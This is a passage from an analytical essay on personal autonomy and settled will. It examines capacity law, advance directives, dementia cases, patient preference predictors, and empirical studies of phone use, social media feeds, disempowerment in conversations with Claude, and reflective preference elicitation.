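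Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes. When energy suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to find the cheapest, and it is reasonable to assume they would rather pay less. As with the bridge, they are wrong about a fact, and their goal isn't in dispute. Infante and colleagues also allow that a model of the mind as two competing systems may suit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. Nora may be somewhat like them. If she has been trying to stop betting since spring, her wish to stop is part of her actual psychology, and nobody has to infer it from what a more rational Nora would want. Her assistant could remind her of it tonight, or offer to lock her betting account.

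## What do medicine and law do when a present wish conflicts with a settled will?

Nora's assistant can remind her of her resolution or offer to lock her account, then leave the decision to her. Doctors and judges don't always have such mild options. A patient who needs a blood transfusion tonight will either receive it or go without. If her request tonight contradicts what she has wanted for years, somebody has to choose which to act on.

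The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs most decisions of this kind about adults in England and Wales. Under its opening principles, a person is presumed to have capacity unless it is established that she lacks it. She may not be treated as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise, or before all practicable steps to help her have failed. If she lacks capacity, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests.

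These principles put the threshold view into law. To establish that a patient lacks capacity, a doctor has to show that an impairment of the patient's mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The doctor doesn't ask whether the patient endorses her wish or whether it would survive reflection.

The requirement to "use or weigh" information can bring back questions about authenticity. Suppose a woman with anorexia can explain exactly what starvation will do to her, but refuses food because she is terrified of gaining weight. A court could find that her terror stops her from weighing what she knows, or that she has weighed it and cares most about staying thin. To choose between these findings, a judge may well ask whether the terror is really hers or part of her illness.

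Once a patient lacks capacity, the Act requires whoever decides for her to consider her past and present wishes, but it doesn't rank them.

### Will and preferences

By contrast, Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, so the law must recognize that they can hold rights and make binding decisions. Measures that affect this capacity must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences".

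The committee that monitors the Convention interpreted the article in its General Comment No. 1 (United Nations, 2014). The comment starts from the Convention's general principles, including individual autonomy and the freedom to make one's own choices. States must give people whatever support they need to make decisions. According to a UN Geneva release (2014), when nobody can determine what a person wants, others should follow the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences instead of her supposed best interests.

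The committee also opposes testing people's decision-making ability to determine their legal capacity, and wants states to abolish all substitute decision-making. *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* concludes that the English law fails this standard, even though it takes a person's wishes and feelings into account. The article also criticizes the committee for never explaining precisely what following someone's "will and preferences" involves.

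The instruction to respect a person's "will and preferences" is hardest to apply when the two conflict. Suppose Priya, who has bipolar disorder, has spent ten years building a small business and is proud of being careful with money. During a manic episode she stops taking her medication and wants to give the firm's savings to people she met that week. Both the long-standing commitment to being careful and the present wish to give the money away are hers, and her family can't tell from the instruction which to act on.

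The psychiatrist George Szmukler proposed an answer in *World Psychiatry* in 2019. He defines a person's "will" as her deeply held and reasonably stable commitments, including her conception of a good life, and her "preferences" as the inclinations she expresses now. When the two diverge seriously, he gives priority to the will. On this reading, treating Priya over her objection could be a way of respecting Article 12. Szmukler would apply the same test to physical and mental illness, so a psychiatric diagnosis would give doctors no special power over a patient.

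Szmukler's "will" is very different from Frankfurt's, which is the desire that moves a person to act. Szmukler's is closer to Watson's idea of a person's values. Szmukler's proposal is a form of selection, since Priya already has both the present wish and the settled will.

*Mental health disabilities and human rights protections* describes how such a test might work. If someone is struggling with a serious decision, others first ask what her will and preferences are, and then whether the decision is consistent with them. They may treat her without consent only if she is not acting independently, she is suffering significant harm, and all efforts to support her have failed.

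One objection to Szmukler is that if doctors may override Priya's refusal because it conflicts with her will, they are again deciding for her, which is what the committee wanted to abolish. The committee could reply that the Convention protects her preferences as well as her will.

A more general difficulty is that people change their minds. A woman who leaves her church after forty years acts against some of her most settled commitments, and her new conviction may at first look like a passing inclination. If conflict with settled commitments were enough to justify interference, others could stop her from leaving, and they could stop Nora from betting too. To rule this out, Szmukler needs some further sign that a person's decision-making is impaired. His distinction therefore seems more useful for deciding what to do after someone has lost capacity than for determining whether she has lost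 it.

It can also be hard to say what someone's will is. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, argues that the "best" interpretation need not be the most accurate description of the person's attitudes. The article defends as plausible an alternative reading, on which whoever interprets a person's will must also attend to that person's rights. For example, someone may want both to leave an institution and to stay healthy, when there is good reason to think he will stop taking his medication once he leaves. Skowron accepts that this reading gives no general answer, because rights sometimes conflict, so whoever decides for the person must judge which right matters more. Berlin would warn the decision-maker not to present the result as simply what the person wills.

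Other critics think the committee goes too far in protecting present choices. *Insanity, Disability and Responsibility* argues, very cautiously, that an episode of mental distress can affect a person's agency enough to compel intervention in limited circumstances. It quotes a warning that insisting on everyone's equal legal capacity could sacrifice the interests of people who commit crimes in temporary but profoundly altered states, presumably by making it harder to excuse them.

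In its 2025 recommendations to North Korea, collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025), the committee again called for an end to guardianship and all forms of substituted decision-making. English law still relies on capacity and best interests.

### Asking in advance to be overruled

Priya could try to settle the question herself while she is well by making a *self-binding directive*, in which she instructs doctors to treat her during a future episode of severe illness even if she refuses at the time. People also call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Some jurisdictions in Europe, North America and Australasia now provide for such directives, but the English Act lets people refuse treatment in advance without letting them demand it.

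Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, studied responses to an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK emailed to 20,134 people in 2017. Of the 932 respondents who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% thought it was definitely or probably a good idea for an advance plan to bind a person who no longer agreed with it during an episode. Another 13% were neutral, and 10% were opposed.

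The researchers then analyzed written reasons from 565 of these people. In this smaller group, 463 (82%) were in favor, 37 (7%) were ambivalent and 65 (12%) were against. The table gives the percentage of each group who mentioned each reason or concern. Many people mentioned more than one.

| Reason or concern | In favor | Ambivalent | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illness distorts a person's thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
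| A person's thinking can be valid during illness | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as getting treatment or reducing risk | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Problems with writing or applying a directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Disrespect, or a breach of the person's rights | Under 1% | 19% | 40% |

Supporters mostly argued that when they were severely ill, their decisions were not really theirs, or they were no longer able to decide properly. One wrote that authorizing staff to detain them "gives back the power to me." Most supporters did not argue that a directive would keep them safer.

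Some opponents rejected this view of illness. One felt happy and productive when manic, but expected psychiatrists to see every manic episode as destructive. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Others worried that a directive would go out of date, or that a controlling family would influence what they wrote in it.

The survey shows that many people with bipolar disorder want this option, but we can't tell from it how many do. Only 5.6% of those contacted, including carers as well as patients, completed the survey. Most of those who gave reasons were white British women. The question also began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have encouraged people to agree. Support was higher among those who gave reasons partly because ambivalent respondents were much less likely to explain their answers.

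People who answer such a survey are also probably well at the time. The survey would then record how they judge their later preferences from the standpoint of their settled will, but the question is which of the two should have authority. Still, about a third of those who gave reasons had experienced involuntary detention (36% of supporters and 25% of opponents), so their support can't be due simply to ignorance of what coercion is like.

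When a directive takes effect matters a great deal. Gergel and colleagues report that most respondents seemed to assume that doctors would use it only after the person had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. In that case, the directive records what Priya wants doctors to do once her refusal is no longer decisive. It may lead them to treat her earlier, but it doesn't override a competent refusal. A more controversial kind of directive would take effect even if she still had capacity. Her competent decision in March would then overrule her competent decision in June, and it is much less clear why the earlier decision should take priority.

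Priya's request also brings two of the UN committee's positions into conflict. The committee supports everyone's right to plan in advance but opposes all involuntary treatment. If Priya asks in advance to be treated even if she later refuses, doctors must either set aside her plan or override her refusal.

### Fresh decisions and lost capacity

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) explains in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) why the later competent decision should win. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets each person shape a life according to her own values, even if she uses this freedom badly. He rejects the view that we respect people's choices because they know their own interests best. Many smokers agree that smoking is bad for them, and we still let them smoke.

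Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he is competent when the time comes and asks for blood because he wants to live, Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow, because his plea is a fresh exercise of autonomy that cancels the earlier instruction. But suppose the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also left him deranged, and that he will recover his faith along with his reason. Dworkin thinks that giving him blood would violate his autonomy, even though he is demanding it, because he has lost the capacity to change his mind in a way that counts.

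Enoch reached the same verdict about the weak-willed Christian Scientist, but worried that the verdict might depend on how good the reasons are for staying alive. Dworkin's explanation doesn't depend on that, so it applies to smaller matters too. Nora is competent tonight, so on Dworkin's view her request for a bet would cancel her resolution even if she had put it in writing.

Dworkin calls the authority of a past competent decision *precedent autonomy*, and he also applies it to permanent dementia. A man might sign a document refusing life-prolonging treatment if he becomes demented, then develop dementia and plead to live. Dworkin holds that the man's right to autonomy requires others to deny his plea. He admits that they may be unable to bring themselves to refuse him, and that refusing may be inhumane, but he says that treating him for these reasons violates his autonomy.

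This goes further than the example of the Witness can support. Dworkin argues that regret alone can't justify refusing the blood, since a competent Witness who asked for it would regret it too and should still be given it. But the deranged Witness has lost his capacity and will also regret the transfusion when he recovers. The example leaves open whether lost capacity would be enough to justify refusing if he were never going to recover. Priya will probably return to her old values and have to live with what her doctors did, but a person with advanced dementia won't.

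### Margo's happiness

The best-known case in this debate is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. Carter (2022) recounts in *Advance Directives* that she painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and that Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if, before her illness, she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment in the event of dementia.

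Dworkin argued that Margo's directive should be followed for the sake of her good as well as her autonomy. He distinguished *experiential interests*, in things we do because we like the experience of them, from *critical interests*, in what makes a life genuinely better. Margo has an experiential interest in more afternoons of painting. But in Dworkin's view, she can no longer form opinions about how her life as a whole should go, so the directive still expresses her critical interests. On his account, if she had thought that years of dementia would spoil her life, prolonging it would be bad for her, however much she enjoyed it.

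The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed, arguing in 1995 that many people don't plan their lives around the kind of overall story that Dworkin values, and that people who sign directives often know little about what dementia will be like for them. She thought doctors should protect the interests Margo has now. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes a similar view, that it is "nonsense" to claim that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many severely impaired patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* adds the argument that a doctor's decision can affect only the present and the future, so it is unclear how Margo's past interests can be relevant to it.

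Dworkin can reply that people often care about things they will never experience. A novelist may reasonably want her executors to burn her drafts after she dies, and they may wrong her if they publish them instead. But burning the drafts doesn't deprive anyone of a life they enjoy. Dresser's argument is strongest where the present Margo would lose the most under Dworkin's position.

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of Dworkin's framework but denies that patients like Margo must have lost the capacity to value things. According to Carter's summary of her view, a person who values something, rather than merely wanting it, thinks she is correct to value it, ties it to her self-worth, and thinks it matters independently of her own experiences. Many people with Alzheimer's disease can still do this. A woman who once prized her independence above everything may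 now care most about her family, though she is too confused to arrange a visit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to have values with the ability to act on them, and that dementia can separate the two. Jaworska thinks the first matters more, so if the woman still values her family, others should help her live by that value, even where it conflicts with her old directive.

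Jaworska's argument makes the dispute less stark. The woman's love for her family is more than a passing inclination, so she has something like a settled will now, though it differs from the one she had ten years ago. It is unclear whether the argument applies to Margo, because she may value her painting or just enjoy it.

Carter instead adapts Christman's idea of non-alienation, arguing that doctors should determine what Margo would authentically prefer from both her current settled dispositions and her past decisions. Carter objects that Dworkin expects too much coherence from a life, since illness, family tragedies and new interests regularly disrupt people's plans. Carter concludes that Margo authentically prefers life-saving treatment, at least when it is painless, and that doctors should therefore overrule her directive.

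This use of Christman's account makes the hypothetical part of his test harder to apply. Margo can't reflect on her life in a sustained way, so to ask whether she would feel alienated from her contentment if she did, we have to imagine her with mental abilities she has lost. She may be appalled by her present life if her old values come back with those abilities, but happy with it if only the abilities come back. Which version we imagine may decide whether she lives, and Christman's test gives us no way to choose.

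Walsh observes in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* that philosophers have mostly given decisive weight to the earlier directive, while clinicians tend to favor what patients want after dementia has set in. The clinicians' approach seems right in a case like Margo's, where treatment is easy and she plainly enjoys her life. It is less convincing for a patient who is frightened and in pain, and who used her directive to refuse the treatment that is now keeping her alive.

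### Predicting a patient's choice

Most patients leave no directive. When one of them loses capacity, doctors often ask a relative to make a *substituted judgment*, meaning the decision the patient would have made. This is difficult and often distressing. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a review in which relatives misjudged what the patient would want in about a third of hypothetical cases.

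In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that would estimate a patient's likely choice from facts such as age, sex, education and religion. Researchers would first survey many people about the treatment they would want in various situations. Doctors could use the prediction to inform a discussion with relatives, or as a default they could depart from.

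An obvious objection is that such a model treats a patient as a typical member of a group. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) therefore proposed training a large language model on a patient's own emails, blog posts, medical records and similar material to create a kind of digital twin that doctors could consult about treatment. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that researchers have since built a similar prototype, though with somewhat different machine-learning methods. Its mean accuracy was 70.6%, about the same as that of human relatives or slightly better.

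Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which language models used interviews to simulate 1,052 people. The models matched the participants' answers to a social survey about 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If a participant repeated 80% of her answers, the model would get about 68% of them right. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that those models were given the interview transcripts, so their results are little evidence of how well a model trained on years of scattered messages would do.

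Better models may soon do better than this. The harder problem is whether a perfect prediction would respect the patient's autonomy.

In *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, Mainz (2022) argues that correctly predicting what treatment a patient would want might not be enough to respect their autonomy, because people also care about how others decide for them. Mainz calls these concerns second-order preferences. They differ from Frankfurt's second-order volitions, which concern which desires move a person to act. In Mainz's example, Adam has not spoken to his mother for years and strongly wants her to have no say in his treatment. He is now unconscious after a brain hemorrhage. His mother rightly believes that he wouldn't want to stay on life support, but all his other relatives believe the opposite. If they respect his wish to exclude her, he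 will stay on life support against his own preference.

The example shows that the two kinds of preference can conflict, but it isn't a good objection to the predictor. Software could correctly predict that Adam wants to come off life support, and his mother would have no say. Mainz has better evidence from a study where roughly 15% of patients didn't want anyone to use a predictor on them. If Adam were one of these patients and wanted his sister to decide, using the software would mean ignoring that wish, even if it correctly predicted the treatment he wanted.

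Mainz sees no principled reason to put preferences about treatment ahead of preferences about who decides. Defenders of the predictor point to evidence that most patients care more about getting the treatment they want than about who decides. That evidence supports using the predictor by default when nobody knows what a patient thinks of it, but not when a patient has objected. Using the predictor to guess whether a patient would object to it raises the same question again, and Mainz worries that this leads to an infinite regress. Doctors can avoid the regress by asking patients while they are still competent. Mainz's objection also applies to relatives who guess what a patient would choose, so Mainz recommends keeping the predictor and finding better ways to take account of preferences about who decides.

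In the latest proposals, Earp and colleagues say that, wherever possible, people should choose in advance which of their data a model may use. If a patient is known to have wanted the predictor, the default should be to use it. Otherwise, families should help decide whether to consult it. Earp (2025) had already agreed with critics that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying someone's treatment preferences. These safeguards answer Mainz's objection fairly well for patients who have said what they want, but they don't solve the problem for everyone else.

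Funer and Hempeler offer a more basic argument, that someone who signs an advance directive makes a decision and authorizes others to carry it out. A prediction, however accurate, is only evidence of what she would have decided. Groll similarly objects to the doctor who treated Bob's refusal as one piece of evidence about what was good for him. In 1986, Ronald Dworkin likewise limited precedent autonomy to decisions people had actually made. He thought speculation about what a patient would have chosen could help show what was good for her, but that her right to shape her own life didn't entitle others to shape it for her.

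Funer and Hempeler conclude that developers should put at least as much effort into helping people write directives as into predicting what patients would want. That seems sensible, but decades of campaigns to promote directives have had limited success. When a patient has neither a directive nor relatives to ask, a doctor may have to choose between a prediction of that patient's wishes and a guess about what most people would want.

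Developers of patient preference predictors also have to decide whether to predict what a patient would choose or what her deeper values support, because panic or weakness of will can make the two conflict. Earp and colleagues say that the predictor should follow the values, as with a patient whose morbid fear of needles would have made him refuse an injection. Enoch reached a similar conclusion about his unconscious patient. If the patient were awake and competent, his refusal would settle the matter under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Doctors who followed such a predictor would therefore give him a treatment that he could have refused if they had been able to ask him.

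This aim also makes the predictor hard to test. Earp and colleagues suggest comparing its answers with what competent people say they would choose in hypothetical situations. But if a man would refuse the injection out of fear, a predictor that correctly identified his deeper values would recommend the injection, and that answer would count as a mistake. The test could show that a model predicts choices well, but not that it is right to depart from them.

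Marchegiani argues against simulating the patient. If a patient's records contain clear evidence of what she wanted, her family can read it directly. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population, phrased in her style, which may mislead a distressed family. Marchegiani instead proposes software that would search the records and show relevant statements word for word, with their dates and context. This is closer to selection than to a counterfactual test, because it gives the family the patient's actual attitudes to weigh.

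The argument is persuasive for single clear statements, such as a message to a friend about never wanting to live on a ventilator. It is less persuasive when the evidence is thousands of small remarks, none of which mentions treatment. A model might find a real pattern in those remarks that can't be seen in any single one. But the family couldn't easily check whether the pattern came from the patient or from other people's writing, whereas they could read the ventilator message and remember whether she was joking.

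## How large is the gap between what people choose and what they endorse?

Unlike an unconscious patient, most people can say what they want, so researchers can compare what they say with what they do. The comparison bears on step 3 of the argument, that a person's actual preferences don't settle whether she endorses them. That step could be true but matter little in practice. If people nearly always endorse what they choose, an assistant that did as they asked would seldom go against anyone's autonomous will.

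Researchers rarely measure endorsement as Frankfurt or Christman defines it. They usually ask what people would have chosen in advance, what people say they want, or whether people later regret what they did.

### Phone use

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads. Participants installed an Android app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The paper defines a self-control problem as using something more than one would have chosen to in advance.

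In one experiment, researchers gave a randomly selected group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. When someone reached a limit, the tool blocked the app, usually with no immediate override, and changes to the limit took effect the next day. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, access to the tool reduced app use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

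In a separate test, randomly chosen participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes less per day, a 39% drop. Their daily use was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that using the apps is partly a habit. Using an economic model that combined both results, Allcott and colleagues attributed 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems.

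The 22-minute figure is a measured difference between two groups of real people. The 48-minute figure is an estimate of how much less participants would use the apps if they had no self-control problems and their habits had time to adjust. It depends on assumptions about how demand and habits work. The imagined participants keep their tastes and learn nothing new, so they are far less idealized than the fully informed self.

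A person can want in advance to use an app less without rejecting the desire to use it. Frankfurt gave no special authority to an earlier resolution, and a person might happily abandon at night a plan she made that morning. The limits are better evidence than a single resolution, though, because anyone who had changed her mind could have removed them by the next day. Most people didn't, so they probably had a lasting wish to use the apps less. We still don't know whether, while scrolling, they rejected the desire to scroll.

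The gap also varied widely from person to person. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. At the start, about 42% expressed no wish to change their phone time, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. An assistant that treated everyone as the average user would badly misjudge people at both ends.

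Sugden suggested estimating how many people acknowledge a self-control problem by counting those who use tools to restrain themselves. By that measure, acknowledged self-control problems were far more common in the phone experiment than in his figures on online gamblers. But the surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched the amount of use they considered ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool would have had less effect without this guidance. Nearly a quarter of participants expressed interest in time limits at the start, yet 89% of those who received the tool used it. The surveys may have helped some people act on an existing wish to limit their use and helped others form that wish.

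People can also use an app more than they think they should and still get a lot out of it, as Allcott and colleagues note, so the app doesn't necessarily make them worse off overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about 22 cents a day. These figures come from 2020, before short videos became so popular, and from volunteers who weren't representative of American adults.

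### What people say they want to see

Social media companies mostly choose which posts to show by predicting what users will click on, reply to or linger over. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this method gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked the user about each tweet, including whether she wanted to see tweets like it.

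Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary). But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses their tweets. So there seems to be a gap between what holds people's attention and what they say they want, but in this study it was small and mostly concerned politics.

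Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by taking the roughly 20 tweets that each user had rated and keeping the ten she most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Attacks on those opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

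Users might want to hear from the other side if they thought about it, but the study didn't test this, and people who make such claims tend to assume that other people's true selves share their values. Milli and colleagues also tried a version that favored less hostile tweets whenever a user had rated several tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side. It may well be a better feed, but the preference for civility came from the researchers, since the users had expressed no preference among those tweets.

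The study measured users' attitudes to real tweets, so nobody had to imagine what a more reflective user would want. But what people say they want can differ from what they endorse. A user might honestly say she wants more tweets mocking her opponents, and also wish she didn't enjoy them. The simulated feed also drew on only about 20 tweets per user, and the algorithm had already selected half of them for engagement.

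People's descriptions of an ideal feed may only partly show what they endorse for themselves. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that young adults clearly distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts that an ideal feed should prioritize. They weighed values such as trustworthiness and relevance against each other and considered the balance of the whole feed, but their choices also reflected concerns about what other people should see. A person can think that everyone's feed should contain more foreign news without wanting to read more of it herself.

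### Conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used definitions much closer to philosophical accounts of autonomy. They studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They count a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgments inauthentic or her actions misaligned with her values. By "values" they mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations, which is closer to Watson's idea of a person's values than to Frankfurt's second-order volitions.

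In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If an assistant subtly pressures her into ranking economic needs above the forest, her value judgment is inauthentic. If she still wants to protect the forest but submits a public comment, drafted by the assistant, that misstates her position, her action is misaligned with her values.

Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for these problems. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". The researchers also looked for signs that a problem had occurred, such as a user saying she regretted following Claude's advice. The exact rates of severe potential below come from a summary of the study published by Anthropic, which makes Claude, and are consistent with the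 ranges in the paper.

| Problem | What counts as severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it actually occurred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Inauthentic value judgments | The user systematically hands moral judgments over to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
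| Misaligned actions | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. Problems were more common in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three.

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, to find out how users felt about such conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that a user had actually made an inauthentic value judgment or acted against her values, but it remained above average where users had apparently come to believe something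 false.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that people approve of some conversations at the time and disown them later, because one of the main signs of a misaligned action was that the user expressed regret. People who say they regret following Claude's advice will naturally give it fewer thumbs up. The result for value judgments is even harder to interpret, since the researchers couldn't find any genuine examples to check that classifier against. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

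The classifier's main limitation is that it can detect delegation but not whether the user endorses the result. The instructions for rating value judgments give the examples of a user who asks more than 40 times whether she is a good person and another who trusts the assistant's judgment more than her own. Both are worrying. But suppose a woman asks Claude whether her partner is treating her badly, and accepts its answer that he is. The transcript could be the same whether Claude put into words what she already thought or talked her into a judgment that isn't her own.

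Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself, and that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A person might endorse letting Claude write her difficult emails just as she endorses letting an accountant do her taxes. They also think people have to discover their own values. If so, a judgment could conflict with values she hasn't discovered yet, and even asking her might not reveal the conflict. Someone would then have to estimate what she would conclude after further reflection, which again relies on a hypothetical version of her.

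Each transcript also covers only one conversation, so the study could miss many real cases. A user may regret a message the next morning and tell her sister instead of Claude, or never realize that anything went wrong. But regret doesn't always show that someone acted against her values. A man who sends a message that Claude drafted may regret it only because the reply was unkind. Some users said "it wasn't me" about such messages, which is better evidence of alienation in Christman's sense.

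The rates of severe cases are also so low that even rare mistakes could change them substantially. Sharma and colleagues compared the classifier's ratings with one person's on 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. A rate of 1 in 6,000 is about 250 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 6,000 as severe, it would produce about that many severe ratings even if there were no real cases, and a check of 50 conversations couldn't rule out an error rate that low. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

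We can reasonably conclude that people seldom hand their judgment over to Claude entirely in a way that is visible within one conversation. But they may still often act on desires they don't endorse, because those conversations might look completely ordinary, as Nora's might if she asked Claude for help placing a bet.

### Asking people about their preferences

A system could also ask people directly what they think of their own desires. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) proposes this for recommender systems, which select videos, posts or products for each user. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. One example is a guilty pleasure, such as enjoying a film but wishing you didn't. Another is what Ashton and Franklin call a "guilty hatred", such as disliking exercise and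 disliking that about yourself.

People can also have preferences about how their tastes change. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. He would presumably welcome a recipe that made him like them, though someone else might resent an app that tried to change her tastes without asking.

Ashton and Franklin worry about manipulation because a recommender system can make its predictions more accurate by making its users more predictable. Other researchers had suggested basing recommendations on the preferences a user would have had if she had never used the system. This requires a hypothetical self, and Ashton and Franklin object that it ignores whether the actual user welcomes the change in her preferences. They suggest that the system predict how a recommendation might change her and ask whether she is comfortable with that. It could also show her the preferences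 it has inferred, so she could say which she accepts.

This is a form of selection if the user already has a view about her tastes. Predicting how she might change involves a hypothetical future, but the actual user decides whether she wants it. The proposal has no experimental support, and people may have no view about most of their tastes until someone asks. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a system might manipulate meta-preferences in order to change preferences with the user's apparent consent.

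Even an accurate list of meta-preferences wouldn't always determine what a system should do. Ashton and Franklin point out that having a guilty pleasure doesn't imply wanting to be rid of it. Nora might call betting a guilty pleasure and be content to keep it. The label also wouldn't show whether she wants to act on the desire tonight, which is what matters for Frankfurt.

### Dialogues that help people decide

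When people don't yet have a clear view, a conversation might help them reach one. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that uses such conversations to build a personal *reward model*, software that scores an AI system's behavior by one person's standards. In the paper's first study, 21 participants watched a character collect apples and garbage in a small grid with four orchards, and judged whether it behaved respectfully toward the other characters.

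Each participant explained her judgments of a few examples. A language model then suggested which features she seemed to care about, along with others she might consider, and she replied. She could then revise her judgments if her view had changed, and seven of the 21 participants did. Next, she answered a question about an example the system could not classify confidently. Another language model then used the whole conversation to predict how she would judge new examples.

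The resulting models predicted participants' own judgments with an average balanced accuracy of 68% (guessing would give 50%), compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. In a second study, nine participants considered dilemmas about self-driving cars, and the figures were 65% and 53%. A simple statistical model trained on 30 of a participant's own judgments did better in that study, reaching 79%. The improvement from reflection is encouraging, but the samples were very small and all the participants came from one university.

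Blair and colleagues say that people facing unfamiliar choices "construct" their preferences, and their interviews support this. Several participants changed their idea of respect after the system suggested features they hadn't considered. This makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret, because participants gave the test judgments only after the dialogue. The system may have modeled their existing views more accurately, or it may have helped them form views that it could then predict. Collecting judgments before the dialogue as well would have helped separate these effects.

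This requires no hypothetical self, because the real person does the reflecting. In a sense, the dialogue carries out Christman's counterfactual test, so no one has to guess the result. But reflection can change an attitude, so what someone says afterwards may be poor evidence of what she endorsed before, though it can still be a good decision of her own. The greater danger is that the system suggests only some of the relevant considerations, and she adopts its framing of the question without noticing.

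Two trials from 2026 tested similar ideas on social media. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe the feed they wanted on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. A language model then interviewed a randomly chosen group about the feed's purpose, the topics it should cover and the kinds of posts they didn't want. The rest received similar instructions but revised their descriptions without an interview.

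Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their first description, and 23% were neutral. Preferences among the others were split almost evenly between the two feeds, which suggests that the interview questions helped beyond giving people a chance to try again. Popowski and colleagues think people struggle to foresee the choices involved, such as how much sarcasm they want in a feed of lighthearted jokes. Some participants probably had a preference they hadn't thought to mention, while others formed one when the interviewer raised the question. Participants judged the actual feeds, so again nobody had to imagine what they would prefer. Still, 29% preferred the feed based on their first description, so we shouldn't assume that what people say after more questioning is always closer to what they want.

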